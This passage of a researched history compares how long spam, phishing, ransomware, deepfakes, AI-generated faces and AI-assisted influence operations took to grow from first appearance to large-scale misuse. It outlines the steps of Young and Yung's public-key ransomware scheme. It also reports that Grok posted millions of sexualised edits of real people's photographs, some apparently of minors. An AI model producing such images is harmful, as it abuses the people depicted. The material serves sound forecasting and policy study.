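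Nagaraja and Anderson expected criminals to copy the spies: "What Chinese spooks did in 2008, Russian crooks will do in 2010". They expected poorer criminals to follow. Well-made malicious software was already for sale, so an attacker needed only social skill and patience. They predicted criminals would target the staff who pay a company's invoices and wages.

Business email fraud fits the direction of that forecast, though it often requires no malicious software. Criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and persuade staff to transfer money. The FBI began tracking it as a category in 2013, but the fraud may have started earlier. Victims reported almost $3.05 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, according to CyberScoop.

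Targeted email makes money differently from Storm's spam. Ferrara describes a 2006 study at Indiana University in which 16% of people gave their login details to an unknown sender, but 72% did so when the message seemed to come from a friend. An attacker has to find out who those friends are, so the bottleneck is researching each victim. That can be worth the effort for a spy with one valuable target, or for a fraudster whose victim handles a company's payments. Researchers later tested whether language models could do this research cheaply.

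According to a 2018 American indictment, Russian military intelligence officers used a fake security alert in March 2016 to get into the email account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and also broke into the Democratic Party's computers. WikiLeaks published party emails in July and Podesta's in October, shortly before the election. Teenagers on AOL had stolen passwords 22 years earlier in the same way, by posing as an online service. The harm in 2016 came from the choice of victim and the decision to publish, so watching for technical advances would not have given any warning of it.

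### Ransomware waits for a way to pay

In 1989 someone distributed floppy disks that supposedly held information about AIDS. The program on them scrambled the names of the user's files and demanded money to restore them. In their 2017 article *Cryptovirology*, the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung explain that the scheme failed because the program used the same key to scramble and unscramble the names, so anyone who examined its code could extract that key.

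Young and Yung (1996) had found a way round this weakness in a conference paper with the same main title. They used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks a message and a different key unlocks it:

1. The attacker creates a pair of keys, puts the locking key in the malicious program and keeps the unlocking key.
2. On each victim's computer, the program invents a random file key and scrambles the files with it.
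3. The program locks the file key with the attacker's locking key and erases the original.
4. The victim sends the attacker the locked file key along with the payment.
5. The attacker unlocks the file key and sends it back, and the victim restores the files.

An expert who takes the program apart finds only the locking key. A victim who pays cannot help other victims unlock their files, because every computer has a different file key.

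Young and Yung proposed that the attacker demand electronic money. No suitable form was in wide use in 1996, and *The ransomware saga*, a history by the security company Kaspersky, says that electronic money did not yet exist. Some people who heard Young and Yung's lectures insisted that no victim would ever pay. After the two published a book on the subject in 2004, an expert on computer viruses judged the book to be of "little practical use" to people seriously studying malicious software.

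Kaspersky calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", which locked the screen instead of encrypting files. In 2012 attackers used a program called Reveton to accuse people of crimes and demand a fine through prepaid cash vouchers. They told some American victims to pay $200. CryptoLocker spread by email in 2013, and the attackers behind it demanded $400 in Bitcoin, according to SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware*.

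Ransomware is the best historical example of a misuse held back by a bottleneck. When CryptoLocker appeared in 2013, the method had been public for 17 years, but criminals had lacked a safe way to collect the money. However, Bitcoin had existed since 2009, and vouchers had already made small ransoms possible. Far more people also kept their computers connected to the internet than in 1996, when they typically dialled in to check their email.

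Cryptocurrency explains the size of later ransoms better than it explains the first ransoms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ransomware’s Path to Product/Market Fit* gives an average payment of $312,493 in 2020, which would have required more than 1,500 vouchers at $200 each. By then attackers had moved from small organisations that paid a few thousand dollars to hospitals, food suppliers and pipelines that might pay millions.

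Ransomware criminals had also divided up the work. Some broke into networks and sold the access, while others rented the ransomware and handled the extortion. Collier, Clayton and colleagues find in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that illegal online trades have generally grown large only where people could rent shared infrastructure of this kind. Like AOHell's users, the customers then need no technical skill.

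Conflicting estimates make it hard to say exactly when ransomware became a large industry. Young and Yung cited $1 billion a year in 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations gives $350 million for 2020, after a rise of 311%, which implies about $85 million in 2019. In 2025 victims reported $32.3 million in ransomware losses to the FBI. Many companies hide their losses, and the 2020 total left out the cost of interrupted business and repairs. An analyst could make ransomware appear to be growing or shrinking by choosing among these figures.

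### The lags compared

In the table, a misuse counts as large-scale once it involves thousands of attacks or targets or, for espionage, hundreds of institutions. The date for ransomware is a range because the estimates conflict.

| Misuse | First possible | First seen | First large-scale use | From first seen to large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1971 | 1978 | 1994 | 16 years |
| Phishing for passwords | Early computer networks | 1994 | 1995 | About 1 year |
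| Targeted espionage by email | 1990s | Public warnings in 2005, attacks by 2003 | By 2005 | None visible, because it was already large when the public learned of it |
| Ransomware | 1989, or 1996 with a sound method | 1989 | 2013 to 2017 | 24 to 28 years |

The delays range from about a year to more than two decades, so the table gives no typical figure that a forecaster could apply to AI. The skill required does not explain the differences, because bulk advertising needed almost none and its delay was still 16 years.

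Detection lags show a clearer pattern. Spam and ransomware are visible to their targets, because an advertiser wants people to read the message and an extortionist has to tell the victim what has happened. Among Storm's machines that were not already on a major blocklist but were later added to it, half were added within an hour and a half of receiving orders to send spam. A stolen password works until its owner notices the theft. Espionage works best if the victim never finds out, and the attacks behind the 2005 warnings had gone on for at least two years before the public heard of them. Even if all these misuses had begun on the same day, people would have discovered spam and ransomware first and espionage last.

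### Is there a regular order?

The idea that amateurs come first, then criminals, then states fits only part of this record. The first spammers were a large computer company and a law firm. Phishing began with teenagers, but organised criminals and spies may have taken it up at about the same time, and Nagaraja and Anderson expected targeted attacks to spread in the opposite direction, from states to criminals. Ransomware fits the idea better, because criminals had used it for years before WannaCry. That attack locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries in May 2017, and the American government later blamed it on North Korea.

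The record gives more support to the idea that misuse starts out minor and becomes more serious. Spam began as a nuisance, phishing as a way to get free internet access and ransomware as a botched extortion attempt. However, any misuse that grows large must first have been small, so this pattern would appear even if early cases did not predict later ones. To learn whether petty misuse is a warning sign, researchers also need to know how often it never becomes serious.

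These three histories cannot show that, because people remember them for the serious harm that followed. Suppose that 100 technologies attract petty misuse and 20 of them later attract serious misuse. A historian who studies only those 20 will find that petty misuse came first every time. Someone who starts with all 100 will find that it led to serious misuse one time in five. (The numbers are invented.)

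A sudden, catastrophic computer attack by one state on another was widely feared but did not happen when expected. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The Council on Foreign Relations article, written after ransomware hit the Colonial Pipeline company in 2021, says that during the wait for a "digital first strike", criminals attacking hospitals and other essential services had received too little attention. States had done real damage by then, including power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but nothing on the scale of the warnings.

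Lack of access does not seem to be the reason, since according to the same article, foreign attackers had been planting backdoors in American networks for over a decade. They may have been collecting information, or feared retaliation if they did more. A state can therefore have much of what it needs for serious misuse and still hold back for years, which is evidence against assuming that better technology will end every quiet period.

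A predicted attack that has not appeared may still come. In 2004, ransomware would have looked like an exaggerated fear. Young and Yung believe that other attacks they described, which steal information without the victim noticing, will also be ignored until a large case becomes public. The absence of these attacks from the record is weak evidence either way, because they are designed to leave victims nothing to report.

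A fairer test would follow every warning made in a particular year, including those that never came true. OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 is a small sample of this kind, because the company wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. In Clark's judgement, everything on the list eventually happened, but it had only four items, all of them abuses that people were already committing without AI. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of warnings of less familiar harms.

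## The record of deepfakes and AI-generated images

Warnings about deepfakes make a better test than the GPT-2 list because many people made the same specific forecast early on, that fake videos of politicians would deceive voters. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. By 2019, much of the press coverage was about threats to democracy and computer security, but nearly all the deepfakes anyone had counted were pornographic.

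### Pornography from the first day

On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. The lag between the technique's release and its misuse was close to zero, because it reached the public as a misuse. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, but the user's code remained on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and others kept improving it.

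In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted deepfake videos online for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed tools to detect them. They found 14,678 in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Of these, 96% were pornographic. Every person shown in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. The four largest sites with viewing figures had more than 134 million views in total.

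The researchers found specialist pornography sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums, and used software to list the videos on the largest sites. They also searched the ten most popular general pornography sites for the word "deepfake". On YouTube they counted only channels that mainly published deepfakes, and on three other video sites they searched for the word and checked each result by hand.

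This method finds only deepfakes that their makers label as such. Anyone forging a video of a minister to deceive the public would avoid the label, and a cloned voice on a phone call leaves nothing online to count. The 96% is therefore a share of openly labelled videos. It shows that pornographic deepfakes were common by 2019, but it is poor evidence that deceptive uses were rare.

The labels also suggest why pornography came first. People who visit a site for fake celebrity pornography know that it is fake, so the maker does not have to fool them. Fraudsters and propagandists do have to fool people, and in 2017 that was much harder. The chance to make money also helped. One service sold videos for as little as $2.99, and Ajder pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that all the specialist sites carried advertising.

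Making a deepfake still took some effort. One service needed 250 photographs of the victim and two days of processing. DeepNude, an app launched on 23 June 2019, needed one photograph of a clothed woman and about 30 seconds to produce a fake nude. Four days later the news site Motherboard published a critical article, and a rush of visitors then overwhelmed the app's servers. Its creators withdrew it after recording 95,464 active users that month. Copies continued to circulate, and two new services soon offered what they claimed was an improved version.

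### Fraud by telephone and video call

In March 2019, according to the insurer Euler Hermes, criminals telephoned the head of a British energy company and imitated the chief executive of its German parent. The British executive recognised the accent and manner of speaking, and sent $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The case became known as the first fraud with a cloned voice, but Ajder and colleagues noted that nobody had released a recording or any other proof that the voice was synthetic. A good mimic could have made the call, though sellers did offer custom voice cloning in 2019, at $10 for 50 words.

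A much larger case came in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

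The Arup fraud was business email fraud with deepfakes added. A cautious employee who received an email from a supposed executive would usually ask to see or hear the person, and the deepfakes defeated that check. They had to convince only one person for the length of a call, rather than a large audience. The criminals still needed bank accounts to receive the money, which AI could not supply.

Fraud victims have a financial reason to notice the crime, so the detection lag was short. Publication took longer. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. A company that loses less and doesn't disclose it may never appear in the record, so we can't infer from the five-year gap between these two famous cases how common such fraud was during that time.

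### Political fakes before 2024

Two political crises in the 2019 report involved videos that were probably genuine. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. In Malaysia, a minister and his supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in either video. Public awareness of deepfakes was thus politically useful before anyone had shown that a deepfake could sway an election.

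Politicians' opponents also had simpler tools. In May 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. The video drew more than 2.2 million views on one Facebook page within 48 hours. If ordinary editing software can do that, an AI model that makes better fakes does not remove an obstacle that was stopping people.

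Deliberate political deepfakes followed. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers used a Ukrainian news channel's website to post a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. The face and voice were unconvincing, Ukrainian officials had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky denied it by video within hours.

In September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, appeared to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Slovak law limits campaigning and news coverage just before an election, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party came second. Some commentators attributed the result to the recording, but the race had been close, and nobody measured how many voters heard the recording, believed it and changed their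 minds.

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, which shows how cheap such fakes had become. The call achieved little without an audience inclined to obey it, and Biden won the primary easily. American regulators fined Kramer $6 million. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

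### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Forecasters had already overestimated deepfakes once, in the 2020 American election. Raterink (2021) concluded in *Assessing the risks of language model “deepfakes” to democracy* that AI-made media had very little impact on that election. The one notable case was a fake persona with an AI-generated face, used in a campaign against Hunter Biden. Most misleading claims came from well-known political accounts and ordinary people.

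According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and invented evidence of electoral fraud in 2024. Later studies found many examples but no flood. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 viral items made with AI in the British, French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

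Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 election deepfakes from a collection by Wired. They found no intention to deceive in half of them; some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced much the same effect cheaply without AI, as with the Pelosi video.

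These studies support the claim that visible deepfakes had little effect on the 2024 election results, but each study's method can miss deepfakes. Fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post, and they may fail to recognise a good fake. A collection built from news reports leaves out whatever spread in private messages. None of the studies compared voters who saw a deepfake with similar voters who did not.

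The attempts continued in 2025. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a wide margin.

The volume of AI-generated political ads finally rose in the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The comparison implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, so little that some of the increase may come from better tracking. In October, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) noted that most of the ads showed Democratic candidates in invented scenes.

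Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that their strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. His victory is weak evidence about whether the ads worked, because parties often spend most against opponents who are already doing well, and he might have won by more without the ads. The size of their effect is still unknown. After a meeting of researchers just before the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, listed AI's effectiveness as an unsettled question.

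Safeguards against fakes were still weak. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Popular chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

The political harm was therefore real but small wherever anyone could estimate it. Heavy political use came late, about nine years after the Reddit forum opened, and in a form that the warnings had hardly mentioned. Forecasters had expected anonymous forgeries, often from abroad, but most of the money in 2026 went to ads by domestic campaigns and their allies. Some of those ads were satire that no viewer would take for real footage, so the $187 million does not measure misuse. Covert forgery may also have grown,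 but advertising records would not show it.

### Spam pictures on Facebook

In the study that accompanied their time-gap argument, DiResta and Goldstein examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the pages had a mean of 146,681 followers and a median of 81,000, so a minority of very large pages raised the mean.

Most of the pictures looked harmless. Forty-three pages posted images of houses or cabins, 28 posted children, 19 posted wood carvings and 13 posted Jesus. A picture of a kitchen received 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions between July and September 2023, making it one of the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook. The page that posted it had previously been about cooking. Facebook published view counts only for those top posts, so the researchers could not say how many people saw the rest.

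DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages into three groups:

| Group | What put a page in it |
|---|---|
| Spam | Frequent, low-effort posts, with either clickbait leading to an outside website or signs of fake followers |
| Scam | Stolen or bought pages, false names or addresses, or sales of products that did not exist |
| Other creators | Frequent AI images with no mention of AI, but no clear evidence of manipulation |

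They did not publish the number of pages in each group, so the share of the 125 that was clearly misuse is unknown. In one clear case, a touring band's page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" in December 2023 and began to post AI images. It gained some 300,000 followers within about a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the page. Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, often from an unrelated subject.

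DiResta and Goldstein's selection method limits what their study can show about the order in which misuses appear. They searched for captions that many pages repeated, such as "Made it with my own hands", then looked at connected pages. They also followed up complaints by Facebook users and recommendations in their own feeds. They recognised AI images by their shared style and by mistakes such as a third hand. These methods make a spammer who posts hundreds of careless pictures easy to find, but a propagandist who posted ten good ones would not have qualified for the sample.

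Spammers and scammers had used these tools since they became readily available, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook*. The popular image generators opened to the public in the second half of 2022, so the kitchen picture reached its huge audience within about a year of their release. Political users were also quick, and this evidence does not show that spammers started before politicians did. In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, published fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked.

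### AI-generated profile faces

Fake profile pictures are the best counterexample to the idea that people seeking money are the first to adopt a tool. The pictures show people who don't exist, so they are not deepfakes in the sense used here. They are made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method from 2014 in which one program makes images and another tries to tell them from real photographs, until the fakes become hard to distinguish. Earlier fake profiles used photographs stolen from strangers, which investigators could often trace with an image search, but a newly generated face has no earlier copy for a search to find.

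This record is unusually well dated because the technology became available to everyone at a known time. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that the chip company Nvidia had released the code for its face generator, StyleGAN, in February 2019. Soon afterwards, an engineer launched a free website that showed a new face each time a visitor reloaded it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | Nvidia releases StyleGAN's code |
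| March 2019 | "Katie Jones", a suspected spy's profile, becomes active on LinkedIn; "Maisy Kinsley", a fake journalist, approaches investors |
| June 2019 | The Associated Press exposes Katie Jones |
| December 2019 | Investigators describe dozens of AI faces in a political network on Facebook |
| December 2021 | A researcher happens to receive a message from a fake salesperson on LinkedIn |

A fake profile under the name Katie Jones listed a job at a Washington research institute. Satter (2019), in *Experts*, found that its 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and an economist under consideration for the board of the Federal Reserve. Specialists thought the profile looked like a state's work, but nobody proved who ran it. NATO StratCom COE (2019), a research centre linked to the military alliance, reported that the profile was identified as fake in early April.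 The operator may not have had time to use the connections.

The December 2019 network promoted The Beauty of Life, an outlet that Facebook linked to the American publisher Epoch Media Group. The Atlantic Council's investigative unit, DFRLab (2019), and the analysis company Graphika called the network the first large-scale use of fake faces they knew of. By September 2020, Graphika was saying that the tactic "has exploded in the last year" (The Next Web, 2020). Bond (2022) reported in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* that Meta had found AI faces in more than two-thirds of the influence operations it removed in 2022.

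The commercial accounts were discovered much later. The fake salesperson of December 2021 had a profile picture with one earring and hair that faded into the background. Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *This salesperson does not exist*, followed LinkedIn's recommendations from that profile to others and collected 1,003 accounts that claimed to work for at least 63 companies. A detection company tested 975 of the pictures and was more than 90% confident that 968 were AI-generated. Some of the accounts came from marketing firms, at least one of which advertised "AI-generated avatars".

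Goldstein and DiResta discovered these accounts by chance, so sales firms may have been using fake faces for years. LinkedIn gave researchers little data, and specialists in fake accounts were mostly looking at politics. Katie Jones was discovered almost three years before the fake salesperson, but the two kinds of use may have begun closer together. The suspected espionage began by March 2019, about a month after the code came out, so commercial users could have begun as early only if they started almost immediately after the release.

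A LinkedIn profile under the name Maisy Kinsley posed as a Bloomberg journalist, connected with more than 195 people and followed investors who were betting against the car company Tesla. Several said it had tried to get their personal information. Its operator's motive is unknown, but money is an obvious possibility. The safest reading is that spies and people with a financial interest began misusing AI-generated images at about the same time, and that political networks followed within ten months. Nothing suggests that any of them needed to learn the method from spammers.

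The inequality from the theories section explains the speed of adoption. A propaganda office that adopts a language model has to check what it writes, but a generated face takes a minute to download, and an operator can see at once whether it is usable. Switching takes almost no effort, and it seemed to reduce risk, because image searches could not match the new faces to existing photos. But Ben Nimmo, who led Meta's investigations of such operations, told Bond that the faces made accounts easier to spot. The generator always put the eyes in the same place, and trained investigators learned to notice this.

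That flaw also let researchers estimate how common the faces were. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, checked 254,275 accounts active on Twitter on one day in June 2023. They estimated that 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used GAN faces, or roughly 10,000 accounts each day. They regarded these figures as minimums because their method would miss faces from newer generators. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, found AI-generated faces in 0.052% of nearly 15 million profile pictures.

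Yang and colleagues also gathered 1,420 such accounts from known groups. One group of 246 promoted scams with forged screenshots of Elon Musk's posts. The largest, with 1,066 accounts, amplified an odd mix that included Musk, Fox News, the American president and an anime distributor, and the researchers could not work out why. By 2023, a fake face no longer helped much in telling whether an account was political or commercial.

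### Grok and the effect of easy access

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, would edit photographs of real people on request. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's public account would post the altered picture. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

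Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by AI models with some checks by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million |
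| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images from late December to early January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions, but even the lowest indicates abuse on a very large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, counted swimwear as sexual, and none of the three could check whether each person had agreed to the picture. The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

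DeepNude could already undress people in photographs six and a half years earlier, and Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than pictures, so the totals are not directly comparable. Users of that forum had to find it first, and often had to learn a tool or pay someone, whereas Grok put the victim's photograph, the editing tool and the audience in the same place. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described this abuse as having moved from obscure parts of the internet to a mainstream platform.

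This is good evidence that ease of access can matter more than the time since a technique was invented. A forecaster who counted years from 2017 or 2019 would have had no reason to expect a surge in the last week of 2025, but one who watched for a popular product to offer the feature with few restrictions would have had a much better chance of predicting it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, use the episode to distinguish harms that a product makes possible on release from harms that require skilled adaptation.

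Other things had changed besides ease of use. Musk's posts advertised the feature, xAI promoted Grok as having few limits on sexual content, and users could see others doing the same without punishment. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which helps to separate these causes. The number of images fell significantly, though the technology and its notoriety were the same as the day before, so a small fee was evidently enough to put off many of the people involved. Public anger was also growing and may have deterred some of them.

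The detection lag was short because Grok posted the images publicly, so researchers could count them within weeks. X then stopped the public account from putting real people in revealing clothing, but according to Conger and colleagues, users could still make sexual images privately on Grok's separate app and website, where outsiders could not count them.

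## The record of influence operations

In 2019, OpenAI worried about influence operations more than any other misuse, but it found none. AI companies have since exposed dozens that used their models, enough to ask whether the early lack of cases meant that the risk was low or only that the misuse came later. The evidence that propagandists use AI is now much stronger than the evidence that it helps them.

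### Veles and St Petersburg

Many of the Macedonian "fake news" sites of 2016 came from Veles, a town of about 45,000 people. That November, BuzzFeed News reported that locals had launched at least 140 websites about American politics over the previous year. Some owners had tried left-leaning stories first, but stories that pleased Donald Trump's supporters spread better on Facebook.

The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, linked to the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, paid staff to pose as ordinary people online. It opened in 2013, and within months the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* described its work on Russian politics. According to an American indictment of February 2018, the agency began targeting American audiences in about April 2014. The *New York Times Magazine* wrote about its English-language hoaxes in June 2015, but Facebook did not disclose until September 2017 that the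 agency had bought political advertising aimed at Americans. By then the American project was almost three and a half years old, and the 2016 presidential election had been over for ten months.

The Internet Research Agency began targeting Americans before the teenagers in Veles did, but the public learned about the teenagers' sites before it learned what the agency had done during the 2016 election. The sites needed visitors, and some of their owners talked to reporters, while the agency's staff pretended to be Americans. Dating the two by their headlines would wrongly suggest that propagandists had followed spammers.

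The number of people exposed to the agency's posts does not show whether it changed any votes. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) matched Americans' survey answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. They studied only Twitter, so the result does not cover the agency's Facebook pages or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats.

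### A forecast and a challenge to it

In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research centre brought together 30 experts to discuss how propagandists might use language models. In the resulting forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues judged with high confidence that the models would be useful for influence operations, but thought it unclear exactly how.

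They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists and to help firms that sell propaganda. Tailored messages and one-to-one conversations would become cheaper, and writers who did not know their target's language or culture would sound more convincing. Operations might also become harder to discover, because a model produces new wording each time and leaves no repeated text to trace.

According to the forecast, a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Progress in AI directly supplies only the capable model. One question the forecast left open was when propagandists who knew nothing about machine learning would get easy-to-use tools. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had largely settled that question before the forecast appeared.

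Two months later, someone leaked LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that people had given such warnings for years and almost none of the predicted misuse had appeared. Only slightly weaker models had been available for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use except one research study.

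They doubted that the misuse was hidden, because so much other misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and machine-written submissions overrunning a science fiction magazine. But covert propaganda is less likely to be reported than a magazine's flooded inbox, because its readers don't know that they are reading propaganda.

Their own explanation, which they took from the philosopher Seth Lazar, was that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They made an exception for personalised conversation, which can persuade much better than a message sent to everyone. They thought it was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud.

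Kapoor and Narayanan also proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent a few months after the leak. Reports did appear. In July 2023, Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* described 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency websites. The researchers found the accounts because some had mistakenly posted ChatGPT's standard refusals. That September, a propaganda site switched to AI.

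In those two cases, the people seeking money started some months before the propagandists, as the time-gap theory predicts. But careless posting exposed both, so they are poor evidence of when more careful operators began.

### One propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news site and belonged to a network with ties to Russia. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets. Its operators then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them, often with a political slant, and left parts of their instructions to the model in the published text. Researchers at Clemson University and journalists at the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, about three months after the switch. By then, a false story on the site that yachts had been bought for Ukraine's president had reached members of the US Congress.

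Because the date of the switch was known, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025) could compare the site before and after it. With AI, the site published more, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans read articles from one period or the other, and they found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

Matching the persuasiveness of the earlier material was a good result for the propagandists, because real journalists had written much of it. The propagandists could already get competent articles by stealing them, but AI let them produce articles with whatever slant they wanted that readers could not easily trace to another outlet.

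The comparison has no matching site that did not use AI, so a bigger budget or a new manager could explain part of the growth. The experiment cannot show whether AI brought the site more readers, because researchers gave participants the articles to read. The yacht story also did not depend on machine writing. It began with an obscure YouTube video and forged documents, and the rewritten news around it probably served to make DCWeekly look like a working newspaper.

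### OpenAI's first cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published on 30 May 2024, was the company's first detailed account of such operations on its own service. It covered two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Several were older campaigns that had added AI to their existing methods.

Defense One's *How Russia-, China-linked actors use OpenAI for disinformation* described how three influence operations used OpenAI's models. A Russian group that OpenAI called Bad Grammar wrote political comments for the messaging service Telegram. Doppelganger, also Russian, posted memes and then had a handful of its own accounts reply "lol" or "hahaha", which led real users to call them bots. The Chinese operation Spamouflage used the models to write posts, and also to fix computer code and summarise what people were saying online.

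Ben Nimmo, who had moved from Meta to OpenAI, told NPR that every operation mixed AI text with human work. He added that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main challenge of getting the material to people in a credible way (NPR story carried by Michigan Public, 2024).

OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation usually posts on several platforms, but real users hardly pick it up, while a Category Three operation usually reaches real users on several platforms. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the material. In Category Five, prominent people respond to it or repeat it, and in Category Six, it leads to a change in policy or a call for violence. None of the five operations in May 2024 rated above Category Two.

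The categories describe how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it, and even spread can be hard to judge. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, included a likely Chinese operation that posted a video smearing a Pakistani activist. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199. The operation's TikTok videos had 25,000 likes in total, and its main X account typically got about 10,000 views per post. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three if those figures were genuine and lower if they were not.

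The same report described a marketing company in the Philippines that had produced thousands of short comments, mostly praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., to flood the replies to news stories. It generated several hundred comments for one television network's post, which received about 23,000 in all. Most of the comments OpenAI traced got no reactions.

In October 2024, OpenAI rated Stop News, a Russian-run set of false news sites aimed at Africa and Britain, Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. Research by the French agency VIGINUM and others later indicated that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those websites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). By then, the operation's main African account on X had 172 followers.

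### From paperwork to Peru

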